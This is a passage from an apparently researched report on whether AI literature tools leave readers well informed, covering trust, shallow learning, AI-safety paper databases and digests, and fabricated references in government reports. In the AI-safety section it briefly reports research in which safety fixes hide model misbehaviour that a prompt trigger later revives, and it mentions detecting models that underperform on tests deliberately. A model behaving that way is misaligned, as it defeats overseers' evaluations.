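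The size of the effect is uncertain. The main comparison seems to treat roughly 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so a few people who gave high scores to everything could have had too much influence. Trust was also high without citations, at 7.73 out of 10, so it had limited room to rise.

People checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), and a "check" only meant holding the mouse over a citation to see the web address. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less. Doubtful people may check more, or a strange address may make people doubtful. Either way, the most trusting readers are the least likely to discover a bad citation.

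People also rated answers to political questions higher. Ding and colleagues think this is because people word such questions to fit what they already believe. If so, the one-sided answers that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found are more worrying, since a leading question could produce an answer that people trust more because it leaves out the other side.

Fluent writing may have a similar effect. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people preferred simple, broad and quantitative explanations, and they note that people can feel they understand something when they don't. Summaries are meant to be simple. One that also overgeneralises, as many did in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, may satisfy readers more than the paper's own careful wording.

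### Knowledge and confidence

People can learn less from a summary without falsely believing they are up to date. Suppose the education adviser reads an AI briefing on watermarks, then answers five of ten test questions correctly. If she expected to get eight right, she overestimated her knowledge. If she expected five, she still has a lot to learn, but she knows it and can ask for help. A researcher has to measure both her expected and actual scores to tell these cases apart. To attribute the overestimation to the AI, the researcher must also show that people overestimate themselves less when they learn in another way.

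*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports the largest relevant set of experiments, seven in total with 10,462 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes several of them in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In the first, 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden from either ChatGPT or a Google search, then wrote advice for a friend. In the second, 1,979 people received the same results either as a set of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT, so differences between the groups can't be explained by one group receiving better facts.

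A third experiment compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview, this time for advice on a healthier lifestyle. People who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and put less thought into the advice they wrote. Their advice was shorter, less original and more like that of others in their group. Adding live web links to the summaries did not remove the difference. Melumad reports in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that people who already had a summary weren't motivated to open the links.

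These results support the claim that summaries lead to shallower learning, but not the claim about overconfidence. People who used AI summaries also reported learning fewer new things. They may still have overestimated what they knew, but they didn't feel better informed than the people who had searched the web. Advice is also an indirect measure of knowledge. Participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so someone who had learned a lot may have written only three lines.

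Messeri and Crockett cite more direct evidence of overconfidence. People who searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew, as did students who answered test questions with AI assistance. In another study, people who were told that scientists understood a phenomenon reported understanding it better themselves, although they had no basis for doing so. The study of students comes closest to the use of AI literature tools, but answering test questions with help is different from reading a synthesis.

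Self-reports and test scores can also move in opposite directions. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement with their work but scored lower than students who used traditional study methods. Feeling engaged is different from feeling knowledgeable, but a student could easily confuse the two.

Strong reading skills or familiarity with a topic don't necessarily protect readers from misunderstanding a summary. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) summarises research by Etkin and colleagues in which people with strong reading skills understood AI summaries less accurately than the original texts, possibly because the summaries left out details that good readers use. When Chan and colleagues tested plain-language medical summaries, people who were more familiar with a topic tended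 to score about 0.8 points lower out of 12 on comprehension. The researchers suggest overconfidence may be the cause. But they tested several possible predictors without correcting for the number of tests, so the lower scores may be due to chance. The pattern was also about the same for human-written and AI-written summaries, so even if it is real, it isn't specific to AI.

This evidence comes mainly from students and paid online participants. No published trial seems to measure both how much researchers or other professionals know after reading an AI summary and how much they think they know. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), participants searched an academic database with and without AI summaries and said which version they preferred. Their preferences don't show whether they understood as much as they thought, because readers who overestimated their understanding would probably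 like the summaries too.

Professionals might do better than the volunteers because they know more and have more at stake, but they might do worse when they read outside their own field, where they can't easily recognise a mistake. Messeri and Crockett cite evidence that people trust AI more in that situation.

### Effects on decisions

Very little research connects overconfidence in an AI summary to a bad decision. The closest evidence concerns the people who receive advice. Melumad and Yun had 1,501 people rate advice without knowing how the writers had learned about the topic. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that these raters found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

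This shows that shallow learning can affect someone who never saw the summary. It is also somewhat reassuring that the recipients noticed the advice was thin and discounted it. A minister might do the same with a vague briefing from the adviser. But the recipients were judging people's own words about healthy living, which most adults know something about. A briefing on watermarks with precise figures and a list of references would be harder to dismiss, even if the adviser understood little of it.

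AI Overviews may also lead people to stop looking too soon. In the browsing data, people ended their session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. Those who stopped may have been satisfied, rightly or wrongly. But Chapekis and colleagues also counted a session as over if the person left the browser for five seconds, so some of these people may have only paused to answer a message.

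### What people would otherwise read

Defenders of the tools can reply that abstracts, newsletters and conference talks also give people shallow knowledge. This is a strong objection to Melumad and Yun's results, because their explanation isn't specific to AI. They argue that people learn less deeply when someone else has already found and combined the sources, as a newsletter writer does. The experiment that held the facts constant compared a summary with a set of links, so a summary written by a person might have had the same effect.

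An abstract describes one paper, so few people would mistake it for an overview of a field. A newsletter has a regular author whose tastes and mistakes readers can come to know. An AI report answers the reader's own question at length and may cite dozens of sources, so it looks more complete than an abstract or a newsletter. It is unknown whether readers adjust their confidence to account for these differences.

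For most papers in a large field, the realistic alternative to reading a summary is reading nothing, because nobody has time to read even all the abstracts. A person who spends eight minutes on a report and remembers two correct findings has gained something. Melumad and Yun compared summaries with web searches that people actually carried out, but many busy readers would not do that much.

Education studies give some support to this more favourable view. *The calculator analogy* describes four large meta-analyses from 2025 that each linked language model use to moderate or large gains in learning. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 trials of personalised learning aids, with 955 students. On average, the aids raised knowledge by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the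 70th. But the reviewers rated the certainty of this result as very low. Results varied so much between trials that a new one could plausibly find anything from a large loss to a very large gain.

These students were also using the tools to study, often for a course with an exam, while someone catching up on a field is not usually tested. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested how people do without AI after using it. In one experiment, 104 people could use GPT-5 on five reading-comprehension problems before trying three more alone, and 97 others had no AI. The paper concludes that after using AI, people give up more readily and do worse on their own. The session took about 13 minutes, so the experiment can't show the effect of relying on summaries for a year, but the finding is a reason not to treat success with a tool as evidence of learning.

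A summary of many papers can also be more reliable than any one of them. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) shows this with a mathematical model. Suppose 100 papers answer a yes-or-no question, and 30 of them repeat an AI's wrong answer. If 80% of the other 70 reach the right answer independently, 56 papers are right, and so is a summary that reports the majority view. A person who read only one paper would have a 44% chance of getting the wrong answer.

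The advantage disappears when too many papers repeat the AI's answer. With 40 such papers, only 48 of the 100 are right, and the summary presents the error as the consensus. In the model, this becomes more likely as writing takes less time. Suppose writing any paper takes ten days, independent research takes another ten, and a tenth of all working time goes into papers that skip the research. Out of every 1,000 days, 100 produce ten AI-written papers and 900 produce 45 careful ones, so 18% are AI-written. If writing takes only one day, the same 1,000 days produce 100 AI-written papers and about 82 careful ones, so 55% are AI-written.

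These numbers are not based on data, and the model assumes that careful researchers make independent mistakes, when they often share a flawed method. The model does show that a reader's best choice depends on the state of the literature. If few papers copy an AI's answer, a person with time for only one text may do better reading the summary.

The last reply is that knowing where to look can be enough. The adviser doesn't need to understand how a watermark detector works if she knows that studies of rewriting exist and whom to call about them. Messeri and Crockett's own account supports this, since communities of knowledge let people use expertise they don't have. Melumad also accepts that AI summaries are fine for quick facts. But the adviser has to remember that she knows only where to find the evidence, and the report has to include the rewriting studies.

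### Choosing what to read, or replacing it

AI tools could replace reading or help people choose what to read. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes one way to do the latter. Students use AI to clarify a problem or suggest search terms, then use a search engine to confirm facts and check sources.

Click counts alone can't show whether the 24% fall in clicks from Asta's list of papers means that users had learned to skip irrelevant papers or had stopped reading relevant ones. If the tools improve people's choices, people should open fewer but more relevant papers and spend longer on each. The experiment in ProMarket found no such improvement for Google's Overviews. People who clicked through to a site spent about as long there in the treatment group as in the control group. That result may not apply to researchers, who have more reason to read a paper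 closely.

A trial could test this with professionals who need to learn about an unfamiliar subject. Researchers would randomly assign each person to receive an AI report, a human-written review of the same length, or only their usual sources. A month later, everyone would take a test and predict their own score. The test would cover limitations and conflicting studies as well as main findings, and the researchers would record which papers each person had opened.

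If people with the AI report read as many important papers as the others and predicted their scores as accurately, the tool would be an aid to reading. If they read fewer papers but learned as much, it would be a good substitute. If they read fewer, learned less and still expected the same score, the argument that the tool gives a false sense of being current would be right for those people. Comparing them with people given the human-written review would show whether AI causes this effect or whether any summary does.

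The trial could also test whether people notice what a report leaves out. Half of the AI group would receive a report on all twelve watermark studies, and the other half would receive one that omitted the three studies of rewriting. Everyone would then say how fully they thought the report covered the subject and whether they would advise a school to buy a detector. If both halves were equally confident in their report's coverage, that confidence would not depend on whether the report was complete. If those with the incomplete report were also more likely to recommend the detector, the omission would have changed their advice without their noticing.

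## Can AI safety researchers follow their own field with these tools?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing large unintended harm. Its researchers know language models well, and some have built literature tools for their own use. But the field is hard to search because much of its work appears on forums and company websites instead of in journals, and findings can go out of date within months.

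### The case for building such tools

Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that certain AI applications could help humanity deal with existential risks, which threaten its survival or long-term future. It considers rapid AI progress the greatest driver of these risks. It expects people to handle new dangers better if they can anticipate them, and it wants developers to build tools for this early, instead of waiting for the market to do it.

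The argument depends on timing. Suppose AI models will be able to help someone build a new kind of weapon in 12 months, and a tool that could have warned governments will be ready in 14. If the tool were ready three months sooner, governments could be warned before the models reached that point. Forethought thinks speed-ups like this are achievable, for example by collecting training data for a neglected application. It says a small group can usually do this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous application may need wide agreement. It suggests that perhaps 30% of people who work on existential risk should already be working on such speed-ups.

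Literature tools fit the category Forethought calls epistemic applications, which help people work out what is true. Forethought's examples include forecasting, automated fact-checking, and a database that compares each new finding with what an organisation already believes and flags plans that may need rethinking.

Forethought acknowledges several objections. Companies will build profitable tools anyway, so extra effort might bring them forward by only weeks or months. The next generation of models may make a tool obsolete, and work on useful applications could speed up AI progress. The first objection is strong for general research agents, which OpenAI and Google already sell, but weaker for a tool devoted to AI safety, because few companies have a reason to index forum posts for such a small field.

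The argument also depends on the tools leaving people better informed. Forethought recommends making sure that people are eager to use them. But if a tool gives its users a false sense of being up to date, wider use makes matters worse. Forethought's recommendation to develop good tests of the tools should therefore come first.

### Work outside the journals

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, gives an idea of what a search of papers can miss. Its entry on sparse autoencoders and similar methods, which break a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, lists 44 works, nearly all from a single year. The critiques it lists include a progress update from a Google DeepMind interpretability team that reported negative results with sparse autoencoders and gave them lower priority.

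Anyone planning a project on sparse autoencoders would want to know that. But the team released the news as a progress update, so a tool that searches only academic papers could return dozens of papers on the method but miss the update. The user would conclude that the method was thriving.

Other parts of the field have the same problem. According to Arb Research, OpenAI now puts much of its public safety work in system cards, the long documents it releases with new models. The review also credits several works to forum usernames, such as "joshc", that an academic database would probably not recognise. Even Arb Research's review misses some material, because it uses only public information and mostly leaves out tweets, shared documents and chat servers.

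When Arb Research searched arXiv for the keyword "alignment", it also got papers on aligning sequences, which have nothing to do with AI safety. The same search can miss relevant work, because some academics write "steerability" when they mean something close to alignment.

### Findings that date within months

One method in the 2025 review is inoculation prompting, in which researchers prompt a model to misbehave mildly during training in the hope that the misbehaviour won't spread to the rest of its conduct. The review's coverage ends on 30 November 2025. Five months later, a paper reported that this method and two other common fixes can hide misbehaviour without removing it. The model passes general tests but misbehaves again when certain features of a prompt trigger it, such as a resemblance to the training material.

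This account of the paper comes from *Daily AI Paper Report (2026-04-30)* (2026), an automated digest. The digest notes that the experiments were small and that the results may not apply to how companies train their products. The fixes may still be useful, but a researcher who learned about inoculation prompting from the review, or from an AI tool that relied on it, would not know that anyone had raised the problem.

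AI tools can fall further behind than a yearly review. When Asai and colleagues first described OpenScholar, the newest papers in its library were from October 2024. The review covers the year beginning 30 November 2024, so that library would have contained almost none of the works reviewed. OpenScholar's web search could find newer papers but not forum posts. A model that answers only from its training data cannot cover newer work, because that data ends some months before the model's release.

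Facts about the models go out of date fastest. The review rates Alibaba's Qwen3 as roughly level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was a useful comparison in late 2025. By the time Al Kalbani and colleagues ran their storm study in 2026, NotebookLM was using Gemini 3.5. An AI tool that quoted the comparison without its date would cite the review correctly but give readers outdated information.

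### How Arb Research made its review

Arb Research calls its review shallow because the team spent only about two hours on each entry and had specialist knowledge of almost none of the subjects. The review sorts the field into around 70 research agendas, or groups of projects with similar methods or aims. The entries therefore took about 140 hours in total, not counting time spent collecting the material.

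The team gathered every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and every paper by about 120 researchers. They also took every post on the Alignment Forum and every post about AI on LessWrong, a larger forum where many safety researchers publish. They added links from other people's reading lists, conference pages and a year of Twitter, for a total of more than 3,000. A language model filtered out those that looked irrelevant and assigned the others to agendas.

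*Methodology*, a page on the review's website, reports that the model's filtering had "systematic omissions". The team therefore set the filter to discard links cautiously, went through the remaining ones by hand, and added many that the software had not found. They also asked a model to revise their list of agendas to fit the papers, but the results weren't very good. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao and colleagues similarly found that AI drafts did much worse than human ones on structure. Ten of the team's friends in AI safety reviewed the roughly 80-page draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to look over the parts they knew best.

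Arb Research doesn't report how many relevant links the filter dropped. It has published its 3,300 candidate links and its code, so someone could estimate the number by reading a sample of the rejected links. That would give a recall figure for AI safety research, which would be more useful here than the figures from medicine.

The finished review has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Arb Research says the number rose because the field grew and the team searched harder. It estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year. Growth alone would have raised the 300 links in 2024 to 360 in 2025, so most of the increase must have come from the harder search or from broader coverage. The same effort in 2024 might have produced about 670 links (800 / 1.2), which would mean that the 2024 edition missed more than half of what it could have included.

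People also leave things out. When readers pointed out omissions in the first edition, a co-author who posts as technicalities blamed a poor memory and added the missing work.

### Invented titles in the published review

The 2025 edition also had an error that poor memory doesn't explain. In the comments, a researcher at AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, reported that the entry on its work listed three papers that did not exist. The links led to real AE Studio papers, but the titles were made up. One made-up title was "Learning Representations of Alignment", while one of the real papers is called "Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap".

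The entry also cited a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", that did not seem to exist either. Its web address contained the words "slug" and "example-critique", which programmers use as placeholders for a real address. The commenter said the titles were plausible combinations of themes in the company's work, suspected that a language model had written them, and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

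*The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, the corrected entry on the review's website, lists the three real papers and no critique. The authors don't seem to have publicly explained how the titles got in. When another reader asked how much AI had helped with the post, one author replied that the team had written the review entirely themselves and pointed to the list of ways they had used language models. It includes extracting details such as titles from web pages and formatting the final text. Either step could have produced the errors, even if people wrote every description. Arb Research says it gave the models one simple task at a time and closely watched the results.

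A link checker such as urlhealth would probably have flagged the critique but passed the three papers, because their links worked. To catch all four errors, a program would have to open each page and compare its title with the one in the review. This check takes little effort and would suit any list of references that a language model has handled.

At least one kind of error remained after the correction. The review credits the same paper on inoculation prompting to Nevan Wichers and colleagues in one entry and to Said Boulite and colleagues in its entry on synthetic data. The synthetic data entry also credits "Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" to Haotian Jiang and colleagues, while another part of the review credits what seems to be the same work to Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. The author lists in the synthetic data entry are probably wrong, because that entry names Wichers and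 Wen among the people in the area, but not Boulite or Jiang. A faulty script could have caused this as easily as a language model.

Four invented items among 800 links come to 0.5%, close to the excess of untraceable references that Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated for arXiv papers in 2025. The true rate may be higher, because the four were found only when somebody who knew the papers read the entry. Publishing a review where the people it describes will see it makes such mistakes more likely to be caught. Nobody from AE Studio would have seen the same mistakes in a private report from a research agent.

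### Four thousand papers read by Claude

In 2026, a former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety built a much larger collection in about a month, leaving nearly all the reading to Claude. The goal was to find datasets and techniques that ordinary searches missed because they appeared only in little-known papers.

The builder first asked Claude for as many AI safety papers as it could find, along with any existing lists, which produced about 350. The next step was to collect every paper that cited at least three of these, which came to roughly 8,000. Claude picked out and read about 3,000 that it was confident were about AI safety. For each paper, it wrote a summary, tagged the topic, and recorded details such as the authors and year. The finished database held close to 4,000 papers, somewhat more than these steps account for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read about 70% of them and Claude Opus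 4.6 read the rest, because the builder switched to the cheaper Sonnet once the number of papers became clear.

The citation rule would keep a good paper on a new problem out of the database if it cited mostly forum posts. The rule also favours recent work, because a paper can cite only what came before it, so the builder expected gaps in 2020 and 2021. OpenScholar prefers highly cited papers, which favours older work. A researcher who used both tools would therefore avoid some of the gaps in each.

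The builder didn't describe any check of Claude's summaries or tags against the papers, and advised readers not to rely much on its scores for novelty and applicability. The tags also warrant caution, because Claude Code misreported which articles in the storm study described a particular weather feature, and applying a tag such as "uses sparse autoencoders" requires a similar judgement. If Claude leaves the tag off a relevant paper, a search by tag won't find it.

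Readers mostly criticised the coverage. One said the database needed LessWrong posts and offered a list of authors to include. Another, a former member of Anthropic's interpretability team, suggested adding the articles the team publishes on its website. This reader said the team's monthly updates were valuable and the web versions of its papers contained many extra results. The builder found that the database had arXiv versions of most of the articles but lacked two. It also had nothing from Distill, the online journal that published Olah and Carter's essay on research debt. A third reader thought the categories were too broad, since "adversarial robustness" covered several quite different kinds of attack.

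The builder agreed about the forum posts and began adding them from an existing dataset of alignment research, but the dataset's maintainer warned that it did not yet collect comments. This is a serious gap, because the warning about the invented titles in Arb Research's review was a comment. A tool that had copied the review before the correction could keep repeating the false titles, with no access to that comment.

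The database is still useful for choosing what to read. The builder used it to find datasets for another project, and a wrong summary does little harm to someone who then opens the paper. Asking a model to summarise the field from 4,000 unchecked summaries would be much riskier, because errors would be harder to trace and readers would not see that forum posts were missing.

### Daily digests and monthly selections

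A database helps researchers who already have a question, but many rely on digests to learn about work they wouldn't think to look for. *Daily AI Paper Report (2026-04-30)* selected 30 of 211 new arXiv papers and gave each a score, a one-line reason and a set of tags. It then grouped the papers into themes and discussed five in more detail, including a reason to be sceptical about each. It didn't browse the web, so it couldn't take into account what other researchers thought of the papers.

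The selection is broad for someone who wants to follow AI safety. Only 11 of the 30 papers have a tag that contains "safety" or "alignment", though some of the others cover related subjects such as attacks on web agents. The scores run from 80 to 95 and don't always match a safety researcher's priorities. A set of efficient multilingual models received 90, while a study on detecting models that deliberately underperform on tests received 82.

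Thirty papers a day is also a lot. At that rate the digest would select 800 papers in 27 working days, as many links as Arb Research included for a whole year. A researcher who reads only the themes will save time but may get an exaggerated picture. For example, the digest cites four papers from one day for its claim that "many safety failures are now understood as measurement failures". Those papers can suggest such a view, but they can't show that the field has adopted it. This resembles the overgeneralisation that Peters and Chin-Yee found in summaries of single papers, though here the software generalised from a day's papers to a field.

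*The Guardrail*, a free website, is narrower. Each day it uses Gemini 3 Flash to pick out the arXiv papers relevant to AI safety, sort them into ten areas, and summarise each abstract in one or two sentences. A weekly list ranks the top ten by significance and novelty. Its builder says, from impression rather than measurement, that the model "isn't perfect, but it catches most things".

*AI Safety at the Frontier* is slower, with one selection of papers a month, such as its highlights of January 2026. A monthly list takes much less time to follow. It also gives other researchers time to find faults in a paper before anyone recommends it, though a paper from the start of the month may not appear for several weeks. That delay matters little to most researchers, but it matters more to someone about to start an experiment that another group has just published.

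A human editor can also include subjects that a filter for arXiv papers would never find. For example, the June issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, which is meant for readers without a technical background, covered a papal encyclical among other subjects (Hiscott, 2026).

### How soon a new paper turns up

The daily digest is quick, covering papers from 28 April in a report dated 30 April, about two days later. But this delay applies only to a program that checks arXiv's new papers every day. How long a research agent would take to find the same papers in answer to a question depends on when a search engine indexes them and how high it ranks them. Neither *The Guardrail* nor the builder of the Claude database reports a delay of this kind.

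How quickly these tools find new work would be easy to measure. Someone could take 50 new papers and 50 new forum posts, write a question that each item alone answers, and put the questions to several tools every day for two months. This would show what share of the items each tool had found after a day, a week and a month. Separate figures for papers and posts would show how much worse the tools are at finding grey literature.

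Even when a paper is in the index, an agent may not find it. The digest describes AutoResearchBench, a test in which agents search a fixed collection of computer science papers for those that meet several technical conditions at once. Sometimes no paper does, and the agent has to recognise this. According to the digest, the best systems scored only around single-digit percentages on accuracy and on the overlap between the papers they returned and the correct ones. If ten papers were correct and an agent returned ten with only one right, the two lists would contain 19 different papers, and the overlap would be 1/19, or about 5%.

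These questions are deliberately hard, and the digest doesn't name the systems, so the scores are weak evidence about easier searches. They are more relevant when researchers check whether anyone has already done a project, as they often do before starting one. That search also combines several conditions, and the right answer may be that no such paper exists. If an agent finds nothing, it may have missed the paper, or the earlier work may be on a forum it didn't search.

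## Can officials rely on these tools for evidence?

An official who needs evidence usually has a deadline, little training in the subject, and critics who may attack the answer in public. A researcher who relies on a bad summary may discover the mistake in the following months of work on the problem, but an official may be on another subject by the next day, with the claim already in a speech or a regulation. Officials rarely have time to open the sources, and the minister who signs a document is seldom the person who drafted it.

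Under these conditions, even a fairly accurate tool is risky. In Wang and colleagues' test of research agents from 2025, the average report from OpenAI's agent contained 46 testable statements, three of them wrong. If the education adviser picked ten of those statements at random for her one-page briefing, there would be a 53% chance that at least one was wrong. Newer agents may do better, but she would still have to work out which statements to doubt.

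### Deloitte's footnotes

The best-documented failure involves the consulting firm Deloitte. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which applies to people who must meet certain obligations to receive welfare payments. Deloitte checked whether the framework's computer system followed the law and the department's policies, and delivered its final report in July 2025.

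In a letter to the Department of Finance that September, Deloitte (2025) said the employment department had agreed in advance to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. At the end of the project, it said, the team also used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own platform, MyAssist, for two smaller jobs, shortening a summary of a court case and completing and formatting the citations. The letter does not mention consent to these two uses.

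The team had pasted the complete list of sources into MyAssist along with the draft citations, but it still produced false citation details. MyAssist ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which often invent references when they aren't given sources. Because formatting looks like clerical work, a reviewer who would carefully check an AI-written finding might not think to check a footnote that the software had only been asked to format.

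A welfare academic noticed the errors and told a journalist. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations passed the journalist's enquiry to Deloitte. On 22 August, the Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte about four works, including two books supposedly by legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Paoli (2025) reports in Fortune that the errors also included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. The quotation may have come from the shortened case summary, though that explanation isn't in the letter.

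The *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) was corrected more than once. On its page for the report, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations described the version of 26 September as containing "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Region, a Canberra news site, reported that more than a dozen errors had been removed. In February 2026 the department replaced that version with another corrected one.

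Deloitte also refunded A$97,587 of its A$440,000 contract, or 22%, according to finance officials at a Senate hearing, as reported in the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Some later accounts put the refund at $290,000. They seem to mistake the value of the whole contract for the refund, since A$440,000 is about US$290,000, the figure Paoli gives for the contract.

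The firm already had rules covering this problem. In its September letter, the firm said that everyone on the team had been trained to check AI output against the source materials, and that their review had caught some errors but not all. In an apology to the department six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

Deloitte maintains in a companion document, *Statement of Assurance* (2025), that its corrections change none of the findings or recommendations. This is plausible for a review of a computer system, where most of the evidence comes from the code and not from academic books. But the claim comes from the firm that made the errors, and a department that paid for an independent assurance review had reason to expect every part to be reliable.

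### The White House report on children's health

The US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report of May 2025, on chronic disease in children, depended much more on published research, citing more than 500 studies. *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025), published by the news site NOTUS, reported that seven of them did not seem to exist. According to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s "MAHA" report contained nonexistent studies*, one supposed author confirmed that she had researched anxiety in children but had not written the paper listed under her name.

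The White House called the problems "formatting issues" and declined to say whether anyone had used AI. But The Washington Post found web addresses in the references that contained "oaicite", a marker that ChatGPT often leaves behind.

The government published a new version within hours. NOTUS compared the two versions and found that the editors had replaced all seven references, five with completely different works and two with real studies by the same authors. It wasn't clear whether the new studies supported the claims. An editor who needs a source for a sentence already in print tends to look for one that supports it, much as OpenScholar does in its last step.

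Dyer (2025) reports in *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*, a BMJ news article, that the corrections also introduced new errors. Dyer adds that several researchers disputed the report's use of their findings, even though it had cited their work accurately. Misused findings are a more serious problem than false references because only someone who knows a study well can tell that a report has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Anyone with a search engine could have found the seven false references, which were about 1.4% of the total.

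### A judge reads the references

In 2026, false references came up in a lawsuit about the same department, Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS had rewritten the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The new conditions favoured abstinence and required "body literacy", which means teaching about fertility and how a healthy body works. HHS also cancelled most of the existing grants. Two counties and two non-profits sued.

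*Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that an expert witness looked up seven articles HHS had cited in support of body literacy. Two appeared to be invented, and three were not in the journals named. Public Citizen, a campaign group that represented the plaintiffs, quotes the judge, Christopher Cooper, as calling such references "a hallmark of AI generated citations". The Croatian news site 24sata notes in *Nova sramota Kennedyjeva ministarstva* that Cooper did not find that HHS had used AI. People also cite the wrong journal when they are not using AI.

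On 19 August, *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from applying the new policy until the court reaches a final decision. The references were only part of the reason, and Cooper might well have made the same order if all seven articles had been real. American law requires an agency to explain its policies reasonably, and Cooper thought HHS probably hadn't. He also relied on evidence, which HHS had not rebutted, that abstinence-only programmes generally don't work.

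The plaintiffs did not win everything, because Cooper did not reinstate the cancelled grants, worth about $67 million, according to *Federal Judge Blocks Trump and RFK Effort to Get More Teens Pregnant*, a report by the progressive news site Common Dreams. Still, the case shows why references in an official decision matter more than they might in an internal memo. Where the law requires officials to give reasons, citing an invented study weakens the legal basis for the decision, and people who lose money from the decision have good reason to check the citations.

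### South Africa's AI policy

South Africa lost nearly a year of work on AI policy because of six references. Its cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in March 2026 and published it on 10 April for two months of public comment. The draft proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board and a regulator, along with tax breaks and grants for companies that build AI infrastructure.

Two weeks later, the news site News24 reported that some of the academic works in the reference list did not exist. ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy* puts the number at six or more of the 67. The journals were real, but editors at three of them confirmed they had never published the articles. According to TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026), the supposed authors were also real but had never written on those topics.

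The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole draft on 26 April. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news service SAnews, quotes him as saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue". He thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. The withdrawal became official in June (ITWeb, *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026).

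Malatsi later told a parliamentary committee that his department had learned of the problem from the press. In iAfrica's *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé*, he blames "a massive oversight and a non-disclosure around the use of AI". The drafters, quality assurance officials and cabinet had all handled the document before publication. Since nobody had disclosed the use of AI, the later readers had no particular reason to check the references.

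The department suspended two officials and appointed seven outside experts to check the references and revise the text. It planned to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027, according to Zawya's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*. By September 2026 the minister was promising the draft by March 2027, about 11 months after the first, as Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*.

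Withdrawing the draft was a much stronger response than the American or Australian one, but not obviously a better one. Malatsi said that few people had seriously challenged the content, and that the draft was only meant to start a discussion. The department could have deleted six references and kept the consultation open. But a government that wants to regulate how others use AI needs people to believe it can use AI responsibly itself. A quick repair might also have missed other errors, as the American and Australian corrections did.

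TechCentral reports that in the same week, South Africa's home affairs department suspended two officials over AI-generated references in another policy paper, on citizenship, immigration and refugees. The cabinet had approved both that paper and the AI policy.

### Who finds the errors

iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* describes two more cases. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained false sources produced by AI. In Canada, a newspaper found fake citations in a 526-page health report that Deloitte had written for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The table compares the cases that have some count of the errors.

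| Document | Known errors in references | Who found them |
|---|---|---|
| US children's health report (2025) | 7 of more than 500 | Reporters |
| Deloitte's report for Australia (2025) | More than a dozen errors | An academic, then a reporter |
| ENISA threat report (2025) | 26 of 492 | University researchers |
| South Africa's draft AI policy (2026) | At least 6 of 67 | Reporters |
| US grant policy (2026) | 5 of the 7 articles checked | An expert witness |

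The percentages range from about 1% to 71%, but they don't measure the same thing. The ENISA figure covers all incorrect footnotes, some of which may have pointed to real pages, and the Australian count includes errors outside the references. In the American grant case, three of the five articles existed but were attributed to the wrong journal.

These cases also can't show how often official documents contain false references, because nobody has checked a random sample of them. In each case, outsiders found the errors after publication. But most briefings for ministers never become public, so no journalist or opposing lawyer will look up their sources. An adviser who copied a false reference into an internal briefing on watermarks would probably never find out it was false.

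The cases are also almost all about references that don't exist or have the wrong details. Official documents written with AI probably also contain many citations to real works that don't support the claims they're cited for. A department that responds to a scandal by checking only that each work exists would miss these.

### What the rules now require

Several governments have tightened their rules for consultants. Australia's Department of Finance has added a section on AI to the standard documents that agencies use to hire them. The agency either forbids AI or allows it. If it allows AI, the consultant must explain which systems it will use, how, and how much. The consultant may then use only the approved systems, and must check the quality of the systems' output and keep detailed records.

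If Deloitte had declared under these terms that it would use AI to format citations, the department could have asked for a separate check of those citations. Records of the prompts and outputs would also make it easier to trace an error. The requirement to check quality adds less, because Deloitte's staff already had instructions to review all AI output and didn't follow them properly.

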